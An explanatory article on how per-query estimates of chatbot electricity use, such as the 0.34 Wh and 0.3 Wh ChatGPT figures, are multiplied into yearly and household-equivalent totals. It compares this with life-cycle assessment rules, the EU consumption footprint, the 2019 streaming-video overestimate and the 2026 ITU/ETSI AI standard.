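# From energy per query to national totals: what an aggregate AI electricity figure can claim

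## How does one chatbot query become a national electricity figure?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece on specialised chips in data centres. Both the chips and the equipment that cools them use electricity. Companies seldom disclose how much electricity a whole chatbot service uses, but since 2023 researchers, journalists and a few of the companies have published estimates for a single query, meaning one message from a user. Multiplying a per-query estimate by the number of queries sent in a year gives a yearly total for a service or a country, called a chained total here. Analysts can also estimate a top-down total from servers, chips, installed capacity or metered load, without counting queries. Chained totals often reach the public as a household equivalent, the number of homes that would use the same amount of electricity.

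A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used by drawing one watt for one hour, so a 10-watt bulb uses 0.34 Wh in about two minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills, is a thousand watt-hours. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a thousand kWh, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. Watts and gigawatts measure power, the rate of energy use at a given moment. A steady draw of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, adds up to 24 GWh in a day.

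Language models use electricity at two stages, training and inference. In training, developers run an enormous number of calculations over a body of text to produce the model. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, companies use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final training run. In inference, the finished model answers requests, and most per-query figures cover only this stage. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are word fragments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a token in OpenAI's models averages about three quarters of a word. Longer answers take more tokens and so use more energy.

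Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.13, cooling, power conversion and other facility loads add 0.13 kWh to every kWh that reaches the servers, so a query that uses 0.30 Wh at the server uses 0.34 Wh at the data centre's meter. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of inference energy, uses a PUE of 1.13 to make server-level figures comparable. That value is the median of four facility values, which range from 1.09, Google's fleet average, to 1.27, an assumed value for the Chinese company DeepSeek.

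### The chain, worked through

With those terms the whole calculation fits on two lines:

> yearly total = energy per query × queries per day × 365
>
> household equivalent = yearly total ÷ one household's yearly use

Two magazines published such estimates in 2025. In May, O'Donnell and Crownhart (2025), in MIT Technology Review's *We did the math on AI's energy footprint*, multiplied Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh per ChatGPT query by an assumed billion queries a day for a year and got 109 GWh, enough for 10,400 US homes. They called this "very rough math", noted that the 0.3 Wh rested on assumptions nobody outside OpenAI could verify, and reported that the experts they consulted thought the real number was, if anything, higher. In October, IEEE Spectrum's *The Hidden Behemoth Behind Every AI Answer* (2025) also estimated ChatGPT's impact, using the "scraps" of information OpenAI had released.

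In a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a bracketed aside that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh, but did not explain how the figure was calculated (Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*). In July, OpenAI (2025) announced that ChatGPT users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Multiplying the two figures gives 850 MWh a day, or about 310 GWh a year. Epoch AI puts the average US home's use at 10,500 kWh a year, so the total equals the use of about 29,500 homes, which becomes "nearly 30,000 homes" in a headline.

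| Step | O'Donnell and Crownhart, May 2025 | With the figures of Altman and OpenAI, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per query | 0.3 Wh | 0.34 Wh |
| Queries per day | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Daily total | 300 MWh | 850 MWh |
| Yearly total | 109 GWh | 310 GWh |
| US homes, at about 10,500 kWh each | 10,400 | 29,500 |

Each total in that table is a query count multiplied by a figure for energy per query; none was metered. The second yearly total is 2.8 times the first, almost entirely because its query count is 2.5 times as large. ChatGPT's electricity use may have nearly tripled, but the comparison is weak evidence of any trend because the two totals rely on different kinds of sources. The first uses a round number of messages from late 2024 and an outside estimate of energy per query, while the second uses a company announcement from July 2025 and an executive's remark.

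Multiplying a daily figure by 365 assumes that every day of the year resembles the day someone counted. OpenAI reported a billion messages a day in December 2024 and more than 2.5 billion the following July. The 310 GWh figure is a yearly rate at July's pace. With usage growing that fast, the electricity ChatGPT's answers used in calendar year 2025 could be quite different, even if 0.34 Wh were exactly right.

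### What happens to an error

The yearly total is the energy per query multiplied by the number of queries, so an error in either factor carries through in full. If the true energy per query is twice the published figure, the true yearly total and the equivalent number of homes are also twice the published figures. The number of homes is calculated by dividing the total by the electricity one household uses, so a household figure that is 10% too high makes the number of homes about 9% too low. Errors in separate factors multiply. If the energy per query and the number of queries are each 30% too low, the estimated total is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the true total.

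Adding up billions of queries averages out the random variation between them, but not an error in the estimated mean. Someone who knew the true mean energy per query could predict the total for 2.5 billion queries very closely, however much single queries differed, because the long and short ones balance out. But if the estimate of 0.34 Wh is too low, the total is too low by the same proportion. An error of 0.1 Wh per query, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 36 seconds, becomes 91 GWh a year at 2.5 billion queries a day, or about the electricity used by 8,700 homes.

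Published estimates give a sense of how large the error could be. Bahi's reference value for a short chat answer is also 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. At 2.5 billion queries a day, that range gives a yearly total of 146 to 903 GWh, or the electricity used by about 14,000 to 86,000 homes. This probably overstates the uncertainty about ChatGPT, because the range includes other companies' models. Bahi also picks out five estimates for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini (Google's chatbot) or for a generic large-scale service. These range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh, which gives 219 to 383 GWh, or about 21,000 to 36,500 homes. Even with this narrower range, a headline figure of "30,000 homes" is uncertain by thousands of homes in each direction, and any uncertainty in the number of queries would add to that.

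The household figure matters much less. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported average purchases of 10,791 kWh per residential customer for 2022 in *How much electricity does an American home use?*, and its later tables give 10,457 kWh for 2024 and a forecast of 10,513 kWh for 2026 (EIA). Depending on which value is used, the same 310 GWh equals the annual purchases of between 28,750 and 29,670 homes, a difference of about 3%, so errors in a household equivalent rarely come from this last division.

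### The same chain, counted by people

A second form of the equation starts from people instead of queries. Suppose N people each use E watt-hours of AI a day. Their daily total is N × E, and dividing by 24 hours gives the average power. When N is a billion, the zeros cancel neatly:

> average draw in gigawatts = E ÷ 24
>
> yearly total in terawatt-hours = 0.365 × E

Every 24 Wh used per person per day, across a billion people, adds up to one gigawatt of continuous demand. Bahi uses this relationship to convert between one person's electricity use and the load on a grid.

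The two forms have to agree, and they do. In its July announcement, OpenAI put its active users at over half a billion, which makes about five messages each per day, or 1.7 Wh at 0.34 Wh per message. At that rate, a billion people would draw 0.071 gigawatts and half a billion would draw 35 megawatts, the same as 850 MWh spread over 24 hours.

The population form of the calculation depends heavily on E, the daily energy use per person. Bahi's calculator starts from an example day of twenty short answers, three reasoning answers (in which the model writes out long intermediate steps first), one long document, two images and one task handed to an agent, a program that makes many model calls on its own. That day uses 176 Wh, with a range of 70 to 444, and the single agent task accounts for 85% of the total. For a billion people, this comes to 7.3 gigawatts, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5. Bahi offers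 the profile as an illustration of scale, not a forecast. The same billion people would use about a hundred times more power on the example day than with five short answers each. Query counts can therefore mislead, because a message to an agent counts as one message, just as a typed question does.

### How a refrigerator is different

Scaling up from one unit can be a sound method. The International Institute of Refrigeration, in *Assessment of the environmental impact of domestic refrigerators using LCCP*, estimates that the world has about 2 billion domestic refrigerators and freezers, which use almost 4% of global electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. On that basis, 4% is roughly 1,100 TWh, or some 550 kWh a year per appliance. Anyone can compare that figure with a plug-in meter reading at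 home. Chatbot users can't make the same check for a query, because the servers that answer it are in someone else's building and handle other people's queries at the same time.

Refrigerators also have an established way of stating what a figure covers. Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is a standardised method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw materials to disposal. The practitioner must make several choices before adding anything up.

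She first fixes the functional unit, the defined amount and quality of service to which the result refers. "One refrigerator" is not specific enough. Suppose a large model holds 300 litres and uses 200 kWh a year, while a small one holds 100 litres and uses 120 kWh. The small one uses less electricity per appliance, but the large one uses less per litre of cold storage, at 0.67 kWh a year against 1.2. A functional unit such as "100 litres kept at 4 °C for ten years" would allow a fair comparison. Commercial data sets often define the unit more loosely. The entry in Climatiq's *Refrigerator (market for)* (2024), drawn from the LCA database ecoinvent, is for one average refrigerator of about 60 kg with an expected life of ten years, which at least specifies the object and its lifetime.

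The assessment then needs a system boundary, the list of processes it counts. For a refrigerator, this might include making the steel and plastic, assembly, transport, ten years of electricity, repairs, and disposal. In its assessment of household appliances, the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has separate inventories for use, for maintenance and repair, and for end of life. Refrigerant leaks are easy to forget because they don't appear on an electricity bill, but the IIR's method counts them as direct emissions. Leaving out a stage gives the same refrigerator a smaller footprint.

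Allocation is the rule for dividing a burden that several products share, such as the electricity used by a factory with one meter and many products. *Assessing the environmental performance of optimized commercial refrigerators with alternative refrigerants* studies a manufacturer in central Italy in this position, and divides the whole factory's fuel, electricity and heat among its products by mass. Other rules were possible. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 MWh a year to make 5,000 refrigerators of 100 kg and 5,000 of 50 kg. Allocation by mass assigns 133 kWh to each large refrigerator and 67 kWh to each small one, while allocation by number assigns 100 kWh to each. Both rules add up to the factory's total, and the meter reading can't show which is right, so the practitioner has to state which one she used.

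These also depend on a choice of convention. An attributional LCA assigns a product its share of existing burdens, while a consequential one estimates what changes if people use more or less of it. *Dynamic approach for life cycle assessment* compares an attributional analysis of a domestic refrigerator, a long-established appliance, with one that follows changes in the surrounding system, and the results differ by 16%.

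A life-cycle assessment (LCA) can state its methodological choices clearly and still be wrong, but critics can then find those choices. Öko-Institut's *Evaluation of the accelerated replacement*, a German study of whether to replace old domestic appliances early, has separate headings for the functional unit, the system boundaries and the allocation procedures, all before the chapter on data and calculations.

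The functional unit in the ChatGPT chain is an "average query", which Altman's post does not define. Its boundary is unknown, and Bahi lists OpenAI's figure among five estimates that state no boundary. The other published estimates also vary in what they include. Of the 132 in the database that give an energy value, 94 fully count the facility's overhead, one fully counts idle capacity (machines kept powered for peak demand or reliability while serving nobody), and no per-query figure includes the embodied burden of making the hardware. Allocation matters when deciding what share of a model's training to assign to each answer. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the model's development. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would equal the electricity use of 52,000 homes, although some of the gap from 30,000 must come from differences in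 model and method rather than from the added share.

The 2.5 billion messages come from the whole world, but the homes they are compared with are all American. OpenAI counted only about 330 million of the messages, some 13%, in the United States. Which of these choices does a writer make without stating them when she multiplies 0.34 Wh by 2.5 billion, and how much would the total change if she made them differently?

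## How are product footprints scaled up to a country, and do the rules cover AI?

Anyone conducting a formal life-cycle assessment has to document those choices. The rules come from two 2006 international standards, ISO 14040 for the principles and ISO 14044 for the detailed requirements. These standards are not laws, and they were not written with chatbots in mind.

Under ISO 14044, a practitioner first defines the goal of a life-cycle study, including its purpose, its audience and whether the results will be used publicly to claim that one product is equal or superior to a competitor. The practitioner then defines the scope, including the functional unit, system boundary, allocation rules and data quality. Sharing the results with an outside party in any form requires a report covering all of this. Altman's 0.34 Wh figure has no such report, but he broke no rule because he didn't present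 it as a life-cycle result.

A practitioner may leave out minor processes if she justifies each omission, called a cut-off, by mass, energy and environmental significance. Ten omitted processes at 0.9% each add up to 9% of the footprint. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, applies the same tests to AI in its *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) and tells practitioners to watch the total. European rules for construction products cap total omissions at 5%. Leaving out a data centre's cooling and power conversion would exceed that cap, because it removes between 8% and 21% of the electricity at the PUE values in Bahi's database (1.09 to 1.27).

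ISO 14044 sets stricter requirements for studies that compare products. Both products must have the same functional unit and equivalent boundaries, data quality, allocation and cut-offs. Publishing a claim that one product is environmentally better than or equal to a competitor with the same function also requires a critical review by a panel of at least three people, chaired by an independent expert. The panel checks the methods, data and conclusions, but does not endorse how others later use the result.

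The claim that "ChatGPT uses as much electricity as 30,000 homes" would not need review by the panel, because homes and chatbots are not competing products. A claim that a chatbot answer uses ten times the electricity of a web search comes much closer to needing it, since people use both to look things up.

### Rules for one product category

ISO 14044 requires practitioners to state their assumptions but lets them choose many of those assumptions themselves. Suppose two companies sell identical refrigerators, each of which takes 1,000 kWh to make and uses 200 kWh a year. One company assumes a life of ten years and declares 300 kWh per year of cold storage. The other assumes twenty years and declares 250 kWh. Both have documented their assumptions, but a shopper who compares the two declarations will pick the second refrigerator even though it is no better than the first.

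Product category rules close this gap. For a given type of product, an industry group or public body fixes the functional unit, boundary, lifetime, allocation and data sources in advance, and every manufacturer in the category uses them. Two declarations under the same rules can then differ only because the products, or the data about them, differ. Sustainable Brands' *The Role of the Representative Product in Product Environmental Footprinting* explains that, under the European Commission's footprint method, the drafters choose a representative product for the category and run a trial assessment on it. The trial shows which life-cycle stages and impacts matter most, and so where companies should concentrate their data collection.

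Without such rules, even careful studies may not be comparable. ETSI's general method for digital products, *Methodology for environmental Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) of Information and Communication Technology* (2025), does not cover comparisons between different organisations' studies, because the studies would need equivalent assumptions and context. ETSI has since begun to write rules for single products, with a draft for smartphones in *Product Specific Requirements for Life Cycle Assessment (LCA) of Smartphones* (2026). Its AI guidelines are based on the general method and cover everything from spam filters to video generators, so two chatbot companies could both follow them and still publish figures that should not be compared.

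### When footprints can be added

Adding up footprints is a different problem from comparing them, and the result depends on the question each footprint answers. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 kettles and 10,000 toasters a year, and its meter records 900 MWh. The kettle line uses 200 MWh, the toaster line uses 400 MWh, and the heating, lighting and equipment that both lines need use the other 300 MWh.

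An attributional assessment divides the 900 MWh among the products. If the practitioner splits the shared 300 MWh in proportion to what each line uses, kettles get 100 MWh of it and toasters 200 MWh. Each kettle then accounts for 30 kWh and each toaster for 60 kWh. Multiplying these figures by the 10,000 items of each product and adding the results gives the 900 MWh on the meter. Splitting the shared 300 MWh by number of items, as with the refrigerators, gives the same total.

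A consequential assessment estimates what would change. If the factory stopped making kettles, it would save only 200 MWh, or 20 kWh per kettle, because the lights and heating would stay on for the toasters. By the same reasoning, stopping toaster production would save 40 kWh per toaster. Multiplying each figure by the number of units made and adding the results gives 600 MWh, although closing the factory would save 900 MWh.

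| How the practitioner counts | Kettles | Toasters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributional, shared electricity split by line use | 300 MWh | 600 MWh | 900 MWh |
| Attributional, shared electricity split by number of items | 350 MWh | 550 MWh | 900 MWh |
| Kettles split by number, toasters by line use | 350 MWh | 600 MWh | 950 MWh |
| Consequential, stopping one product at a time | 200 MWh | 400 MWh | 600 MWh |

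The third row shows the error that can result from adding up attributional footprints from different studies. Each figure is defensible, but their sum is 50 MWh more than the factory used. Mismatched boundaries can cause a larger error of the same kind. Adding the footprint of the power station that supplies the factory would count all 900 MWh twice.

Consequential figures can also overstate the total. If the kettle line is already full, the next thousand kettles might need a second line that uses 100 MWh a year, or 100 kWh per extra kettle. Multiplying that by all 10,000 kettles gives 1,000 MWh, more than the whole factory uses. Consequential results add up to the true total only in special cases, such as a factory with no shared load where every extra item uses as much electricity as the last. They are still the right figures for deciding whether to order more kettles.

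A data centre has the same problem as the factory, with idle capacity and cooling in place of heating and lighting. If a researcher measures only the extra electricity a running server uses to answer one more query and multiplies it by the number of queries in a year, the total will probably be lower than the data centre's metered electricity use.

### Europe's Consumption Footprint

Even so, estimates scaled up from single products can be good enough for governments to use. The Joint Research Centre's *Consumption Footprint* estimates the yearly impact of everything people in the EU consume in five areas: food, mobility, housing, household goods and appliances. It assesses representative products and multiplies each result by the quantity consumed.

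The researchers choose the products by weight and economic value. The list has 164 products: 45 foods, 34 vehicles, 30 types of dwelling, 37 household goods and 18 appliances. The European Commission's *Sustainable consumption* page still gave that total in August 2026. For most goods, yearly consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so a shirt sewn in Pakistan and sold in Spain counts toward European consumption. For housing and transport, the researchers model the whole sector. They then convert the emissions and resource use into 16 categories of environmental impact, from climate change to water use.

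Castellani, Beylot and Sala (2019), in *Environmental impacts of household consumption in Europe*, describe the two adjustments that come before the final sum, for an earlier version of the indicator. One deals with products outside the list. The three kinds of meat they modelled came to 76.7 kg per person a year, while Europeans bought 86.4 kg of meat in total. They therefore scaled the three up by 86.4 ÷ 76.7, about 1.13, which assumes that the missing 11% has the same impact per kilogram as the meat they modelled. A chained AI total depends on the same kind of assumption, that the few queries examined are representative of all queries.

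The other adjustment prevents double counting. A refrigerator's electricity is part of both the appliance's life cycle and the home's electricity use. Castellani and colleagues set it to zero under appliances and kept it under housing, which already covered all household electricity.

They also ran the calculation in the opposite direction. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry, and an environmental extension adds the emissions and resources of each one. If *f* lists what households buy, *A* the inputs each industry needs per unit of output, and *B* the emissions per unit of output, then the total emissions *g* behind household purchases are:

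> g = B (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up every round of supply, such as the steel in a car, the electricity used to make the steel, and the coal burned to generate the electricity. Because the method starts from the emissions of whole economies and divides them among purchases, it doesn't leave out products that nobody has assessed. It is less detailed, though, because it groups goods and services into 137 broad categories.

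The two methods came within 15% of each other on climate change, fossil resources and freshwater eutrophication (the over-fertilising of rivers and lakes). They differed by more than a factor of two on land use, mineral resources and some kinds of air pollution, and the services missing from the product-based method explained only part of that. Some difference was expected, because one calculation covered 27 countries in 2010 and the other 28 countries in 2011. For AI, the agreement on climate change and fossil resources is encouraging, because both depend largely on energy use. However, achieving it required a large set of product models and full consumption statistics, and the same research centre carried out both calculations.

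The Joint Research Centre tested three approaches, including a mixed one, and kept the product-based approach for its detail on supply chains. The European Environment Agency's *Europe's consumption footprint* indicator uses the input-output approach instead. The two EU bodies publish footprints of the same consumption using different methods, so a reader has to check which one a headline refers to.

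The Joint Research Centre acknowledges that its product data don't fully comply with the Commission's own footprint method, partly for lack of suitable data sets. The meat products on its list are scaled up to represent all meat, but product groups with no item on the list are left out. In a questionnaire on the model's quality and transparency, the European Commission answered "no" when asked whether anyone had quantified the model's uncertainties. This matters because the main result, a rise of about 4% in the footprint between 2010 and 2018, is much smaller than the differences between methods, although an error that stays constant from year to year would largely cancel out of the trend.

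### Streaming video, 2019 and 2020

The best-known scaling failure in digital technology began in October 2019, when a member of The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, told the news agency AFP that half an hour of online video emitted 1.6 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as driving 3.9 miles. Newspapers in several countries repeated the figure, usually as a fact about Netflix.

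The think tank had published its own global total a few months before. Efoui-Hess (2019), in *Climate Crisis*, put the emissions of online video in 2018 at more than 300 million tonnes, about as much as Spain's. He took estimates of internet traffic from the network companies Cisco and Sandvine, and multiplied the share that was online video, around 60%, by the electricity that data centres and networks use per byte. To add the electricity used by viewers' devices, he estimated viewing time by dividing the video data by a bitrate, the amount of data a video sends per second. He then multiplied the total electricity by the world average of 0.519 kg of CO₂-equivalent per kilowatt-hour.

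The model's author meant a bitrate of 3 megabits per second but entered 3 megabytes, which is eight times as much. When the journalist asked about half an hour of video, the interviewee ran the calculation the other way, from viewing time to data, and the mistake made the answer about eight times too high.

In February 2020 George Kamiya, an analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), spotted the slip and challenged several other inputs. The agency revised his article, IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020), in December of that year. It gives these errors:

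| Input | The Shift Project | IEA, December 2020 | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitrate behind the 1.6 kg | 24 megabits per second | 4.1, Netflix's average | 6 times too high |
| Data-centre energy intensity | Average for all data centres | From Netflix's reported electricity | About 35 times too high |
| Network energy intensity | Up to 0.9 kWh per gigabyte, on mobile | Based on viewing time | About 50 times too high |
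| Viewing devices | Half phones, half laptops | 70% televisions | About 4 times too low |
| Electricity per hour of video | 6.1 kWh, later 0.78 kWh | 0.077 kWh | 80 times, later 10 times too high |

The errors apply to different parts of the footprint, and one is in the opposite direction, so they do not multiply out to 80. In the IEA's version, devices use 72% of the electricity, networks 23% and data centres 5%. Multiplying the network share by 50 and the data-centre share by 35, dividing the device share by 4, and allowing for the corrected bitrate of 3 megabits gives about 0.76 kWh an hour. That is close to The Shift Project's corrected 0.78, so the inputs in the table account for nearly all the remaining gap.

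Efoui Hess and Geist (2020), in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, accepted the bitrate error but stood by the 300 million tonnes. Their argument is sound on this narrow point. They calculated the total from the volume of data, so the bitrate affects only the electricity used by devices, which was about 1% of their result. The same typing error changed the half-hour figure by a factor of eight and the world total by 1%. They added that their model uses averages for the whole internet, and that nobody should use it to judge a single viewing or a single company.

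That defence does not apply to the data-centre and network intensities, which account for almost all of the 300 million tonnes. At 0.519 kg per kilowatt-hour, that total corresponds to roughly 580 TWh. The IEA estimated that the world's data centres used about 200 TWh and its data networks about 250 TWh, for all purposes. The figure for online video alone is over 100 TWh higher than those two estimates combined.

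Efoui Hess and Geist dispute the benchmark. For data centres in 2018, they list estimates of 300 TWh by GreenIT, 400 TWh by the Borderstep Institute and 500 TWh of their own, compared with the IEA's 198 TWh. There is no contradiction if the total was 500 TWh, but that is high given that the IEA's figure for 2024, after years of growth, is 415 TWh. Their corrected 0.4 kg per hour agrees with a peer-reviewed estimate for US streaming, but that study described 2011, and the IEA replies that data centres and networks have become far more efficient since.

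Scaling the hourly figure up to a whole company produced the most obviously impossible results when compared with known totals. At 6.1 kWh an hour, Netflix's 165 million viewing hours a day would use about 370 TWh a year, more than the United Kingdom's whole electricity demand. A television programme's estimate for the song "Despacito" worked out at 1.66 kWh per viewing hour. At that rate, YouTube's billion hours a day would use over 600 TWh a year, more than all data centres and networks combined.

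The IEA compares the corrected hourly figure with Netflix's own reporting, but the two totals cover different equipment. It notes that even the corrected figure implies 94 TWh a year for Netflix, about 200 times the 0.45 TWh the company reported. The 94 TWh includes data networks and viewers' phones and laptops, while the IEA itself uses the 0.45 TWh as the data-centre part of its estimate. At the IEA's 0.077 kWh an hour, the same viewing takes about 9.4 TWh, so the gap is tenfold when both totals cover the same equipment. The number of viewing hours also roughly doubled between the first version of the article and the revision.

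The IEA's own estimate for an hour of video fell from 82 grams of CO₂ to 36 in the revision, mainly because Kamiya changed how he divided up the networks' electricity. He had first multiplied gigabytes by kilowatt-hours per gigabyte. He later concluded from newer research that, for high-bitrate video, electricity use follows viewing time more closely than data. Network equipment draws much of its power whether or not traffic is flowing, so an average per gigabyte gives the right total over all traffic but assigns far too much electricity to a video stream. Results also vary with resolution, device and network. In his first version, an hour of video took from 0.037 kWh, for standard definition on a phone over Wi-Fi, to 1.2 kWh, for ultra-high definition over a mobile network.

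The correction also depended on Netflix's choice to publish a yearly electricity total, which Kamiya could test the hourly figure against. Keilbach (2025), in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*, still argues that corporate reporting on streaming emissions creates opacity that serves the companies. No such yearly total exists for ChatGPT.

### The 2026 standard for AI systems

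The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, approved a standard specifically for assessing the environmental impact of AI on 6 February 2026. Recommendation L.1801, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), is now in force. ETSI prepared the text jointly with the ITU and put its equivalent version, ES 204 135, to a vote of its members as a final draft that April. The ITU's work-programme entry lists the supporters as Nokia, Orange, ZTE, two Chinese telecom operators, China's State Grid, the French regulator ARCEP and Colombia. The list includes no developer of a leading chatbot, although those developers hold most of the data that an assessment would need.

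An AI model is not made in a factory, so the drafters had to decide which of the four stages of an ordinary LCA each part of its life belongs to. They took the scheme from *A transparent and standards-based way to assess the environmental impact*, a white paper by Farzan and Kallio at Nokia.

| LCA stage | What the practitioner counts there for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Raw materials | Materials for the hardware |
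| Production | Making the hardware; designing, developing and testing the system; initial training |
| Use | Deployment, inference, later rounds of training, cooling and other site services |
| End of life | Disposal of hardware; retirement of the system |

Initial training is therefore treated like a refrigerator's materials and assembly, and inference like the electricity it uses. A per-query figure that covers only inference is a use-stage figure, like an appliance's yearly electricity consumption. ETSI also requires practitioners to report training separately and to distinguish initial training, which they can measure, from continuing training, which they mostly have to estimate.

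For text, the functional unit is X prompt tokens, Y generated tokens and Z "thinking" tokens for a reasoning model's intermediate steps. For images, speech and video, it is a number of bytes. A 300-token answer is therefore a different unit from a 300-token answer preceded by 5,000 thinking tokens, even if the user sees the same paragraph. Scaling up by this rule requires knowing how many queries of each profile people send, which a message count does not show. ETSI adds that assessments covering several AI systems may become very complex when agents are involved.

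These units don't specify quality. The general guidance is to specify what the product does, how much, for how long and how well. ETSI acknowledges that "how well" is hard to define for text, since it could mean readable, grammatical, interesting or free of invented facts. The practitioner is supposed to add a quality requirement that suits the system. Without one, a small model that gives a wrong answer in 300 tokens counts as equal to a large model that gives the right answer in 300.

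ETSI says that energy, emissions or water per prompt "may qualify as a functional unit" if the figure covers the full life cycle, including hardware manufacture, initial training and disposal as well as the electricity for the answer. No per-query figure in Bahi's database includes hardware manufacture, so none meets this condition. The figures can still be good estimates of electricity at the server or the meter, provided nobody presents them as the footprint of a query. The ETSI text is not perfectly consistent, since its advice on reporting gives "per inference operation" as an example of a functional unit without mentioning tokens.

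Foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt into many products, need an allocation rule because their training serves all of them. ETSI tells practitioners to divide the pre-training and embodied burdens by the estimated volume of inference and the number of derived models, where these figures are available. Suppose pre-training takes 50 GWh and the developer expects the model to give 500 billion answers. Each answer then carries 0.1 Wh. If the model gives a trillion answers, those shares add up to 100 GWh, twice what the training used. If the developer replaces it after 250 billion answers, half of the training electricity is never counted in any footprint. ETSI warns that growth in users will change the volume of inference significantly. It also leaves practitioners to make their own estimates, so the shares assigned to different products built on the same model may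 not add up to the total.

The rule for shared data centres is firmer. Practitioners must allocate the infrastructure's full life-cycle impact to its users according to their usage. Read literally, this includes the impact of idle machines, since they are part of the infrastructure. The rule follows the attributional approach from the kettle factory example. If every user of a data centre applied it with the same measure of usage, their shares would sum to the data centre's total.

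Carbon accounting adds another way to omit or double-count emissions. When an operator buys electricity under contract, for example from a wind farm, ETSI prefers using the contract's emissions to using the local grid average. An operator with enough wind contracts can then report a very low figure. If other consumers on the same grid still use an average that includes the wind farm, the country's total comes out too low. Kilowatt-hours do not have this problem, which is one reason to scale up electricity use before converting it to emissions.

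ETSI keeps AI's effects on other activities out of the footprint. If a programmer uses an assistant and then runs more software, or visits fewer web forums, the practitioner records those effects in a separate "consequence tree", measured against a credible baseline of what the programmer did before. These results describe a change, so, like the savings from closing one production line, they cannot simply be added to a national sum of footprints.

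The ITU and ETSI versions both exclude aggregating AI's impact at national and worldwide level, though ETSI says another standard may cover it later. The ITU could in principle address such totals, since its *Methodologies for the assessment of the environmental impact* already sets out how to calculate the footprint of the whole information and communication technology sector. European standards bodies are drafting their own AI method, which StandICT.eu's entry for *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation* describes as a harmonised calculation for systems and services.

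For now, a writer cannot cite L.1801 for multiplying a per-query figure into a national total. She could cite it for the per-query figure if a company had published one that met its conditions. She would still have to find out how many queries of each size the country sends, and check the result against an electricity total that wasn't derived from query counts.

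## What did the public energy-per-query figures measure?

The most cited per-query figures predate the ITU standard, so each producer decided what to count. Google measured its own machines, outside researchers modelled machines they had no access to, and OpenAI's chief executive gave a number without saying where it came from.

### The 3 watt-hours of 2023

The oldest figure still in circulation is about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT query. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (De Vries, 2023) reached it in two ways. The first used a February 2023 remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model could "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search, and multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. The chairman was talking about cost, not energy, and the search figure was fourteen years old. People who say that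 ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a Google search are often repeating an assumption from this estimate as if it were a finding.

The second method started from the number of servers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT in early 2023, each with eight Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's calculations). At 6.5 kW per server, they would use 564 MWh a day. SemiAnalysis estimated 195 million requests a day, which works out to 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries called this a maximum, and it does assume that every server draws full power around the clock, but it leaves out cooling.

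Nobody metered ChatGPT for either calculation. The second started with an estimated total and divided it by the number of queries to get 2.9 Wh per query. Multiplying that figure by a billion queries a day assumes that five times the traffic needs five times the servers, each no busier than in early 2023.

De Vries had one measurement for comparison. BLOOM, an open model of about the same size as the one behind ChatGPT, had used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. But Epoch AI points out that BLOOM's operators ran it for research, with little traffic and without batching, the standard practice of processing many users' requests at once. Without batching, a chip uses far more energy per answer.

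### Epoch AI's revision to 0.3 watt-hours

By early 2025 many researchers and news outlets had cited the 3 Wh. Epoch AI then redid the estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general-purpose model at the time, starting from the amount of arithmetic in one answer. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. The calculation runs as follows:

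> 500 tokens × 100 billion active parameters × 2 = 100 trillion operations
>
> at the 989 trillion operations per second of an Nvidia H100 chip: about 0.1 seconds
>
> at 10% of the chip's peak speed: about 1 second
>
> at 1,500 watts per chip, running at 70% of peak power: 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 Wh

The 1,500 watts include the chip's share of the server and the data centre's cooling. OpenAI supplied none of these inputs. Epoch AI inferred the parameter count and set the answer length on the high side. Answers in one large collection of chatbot conversations average fewer than 270 tokens. The assumption that chips run at 10% of peak speed is a rough guess, but there is some evidence for it. Companies hosting the open model Llama 3.1 405B charged about $3.50 per million tokens, while renting the chips would cost only 22 cents per million tokens at peak speed. Unless those companies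 were making enormous profits, their chips were running at a small fraction of that speed.

Estimates of the energy used per ChatGPT query fell from 3 Wh in 2023 to 0.3 Wh in 2025, but only part of this tenfold drop is a real efficiency gain, from better chips and a model with fewer active parameters. The largest part comes from a corrected assumption about the length of ChatGPT's answers. The SemiAnalysis estimate assumed 2,000 tokens per answer, about 1,500 words, and Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, which accounts for a factor of four before any hardware changes.

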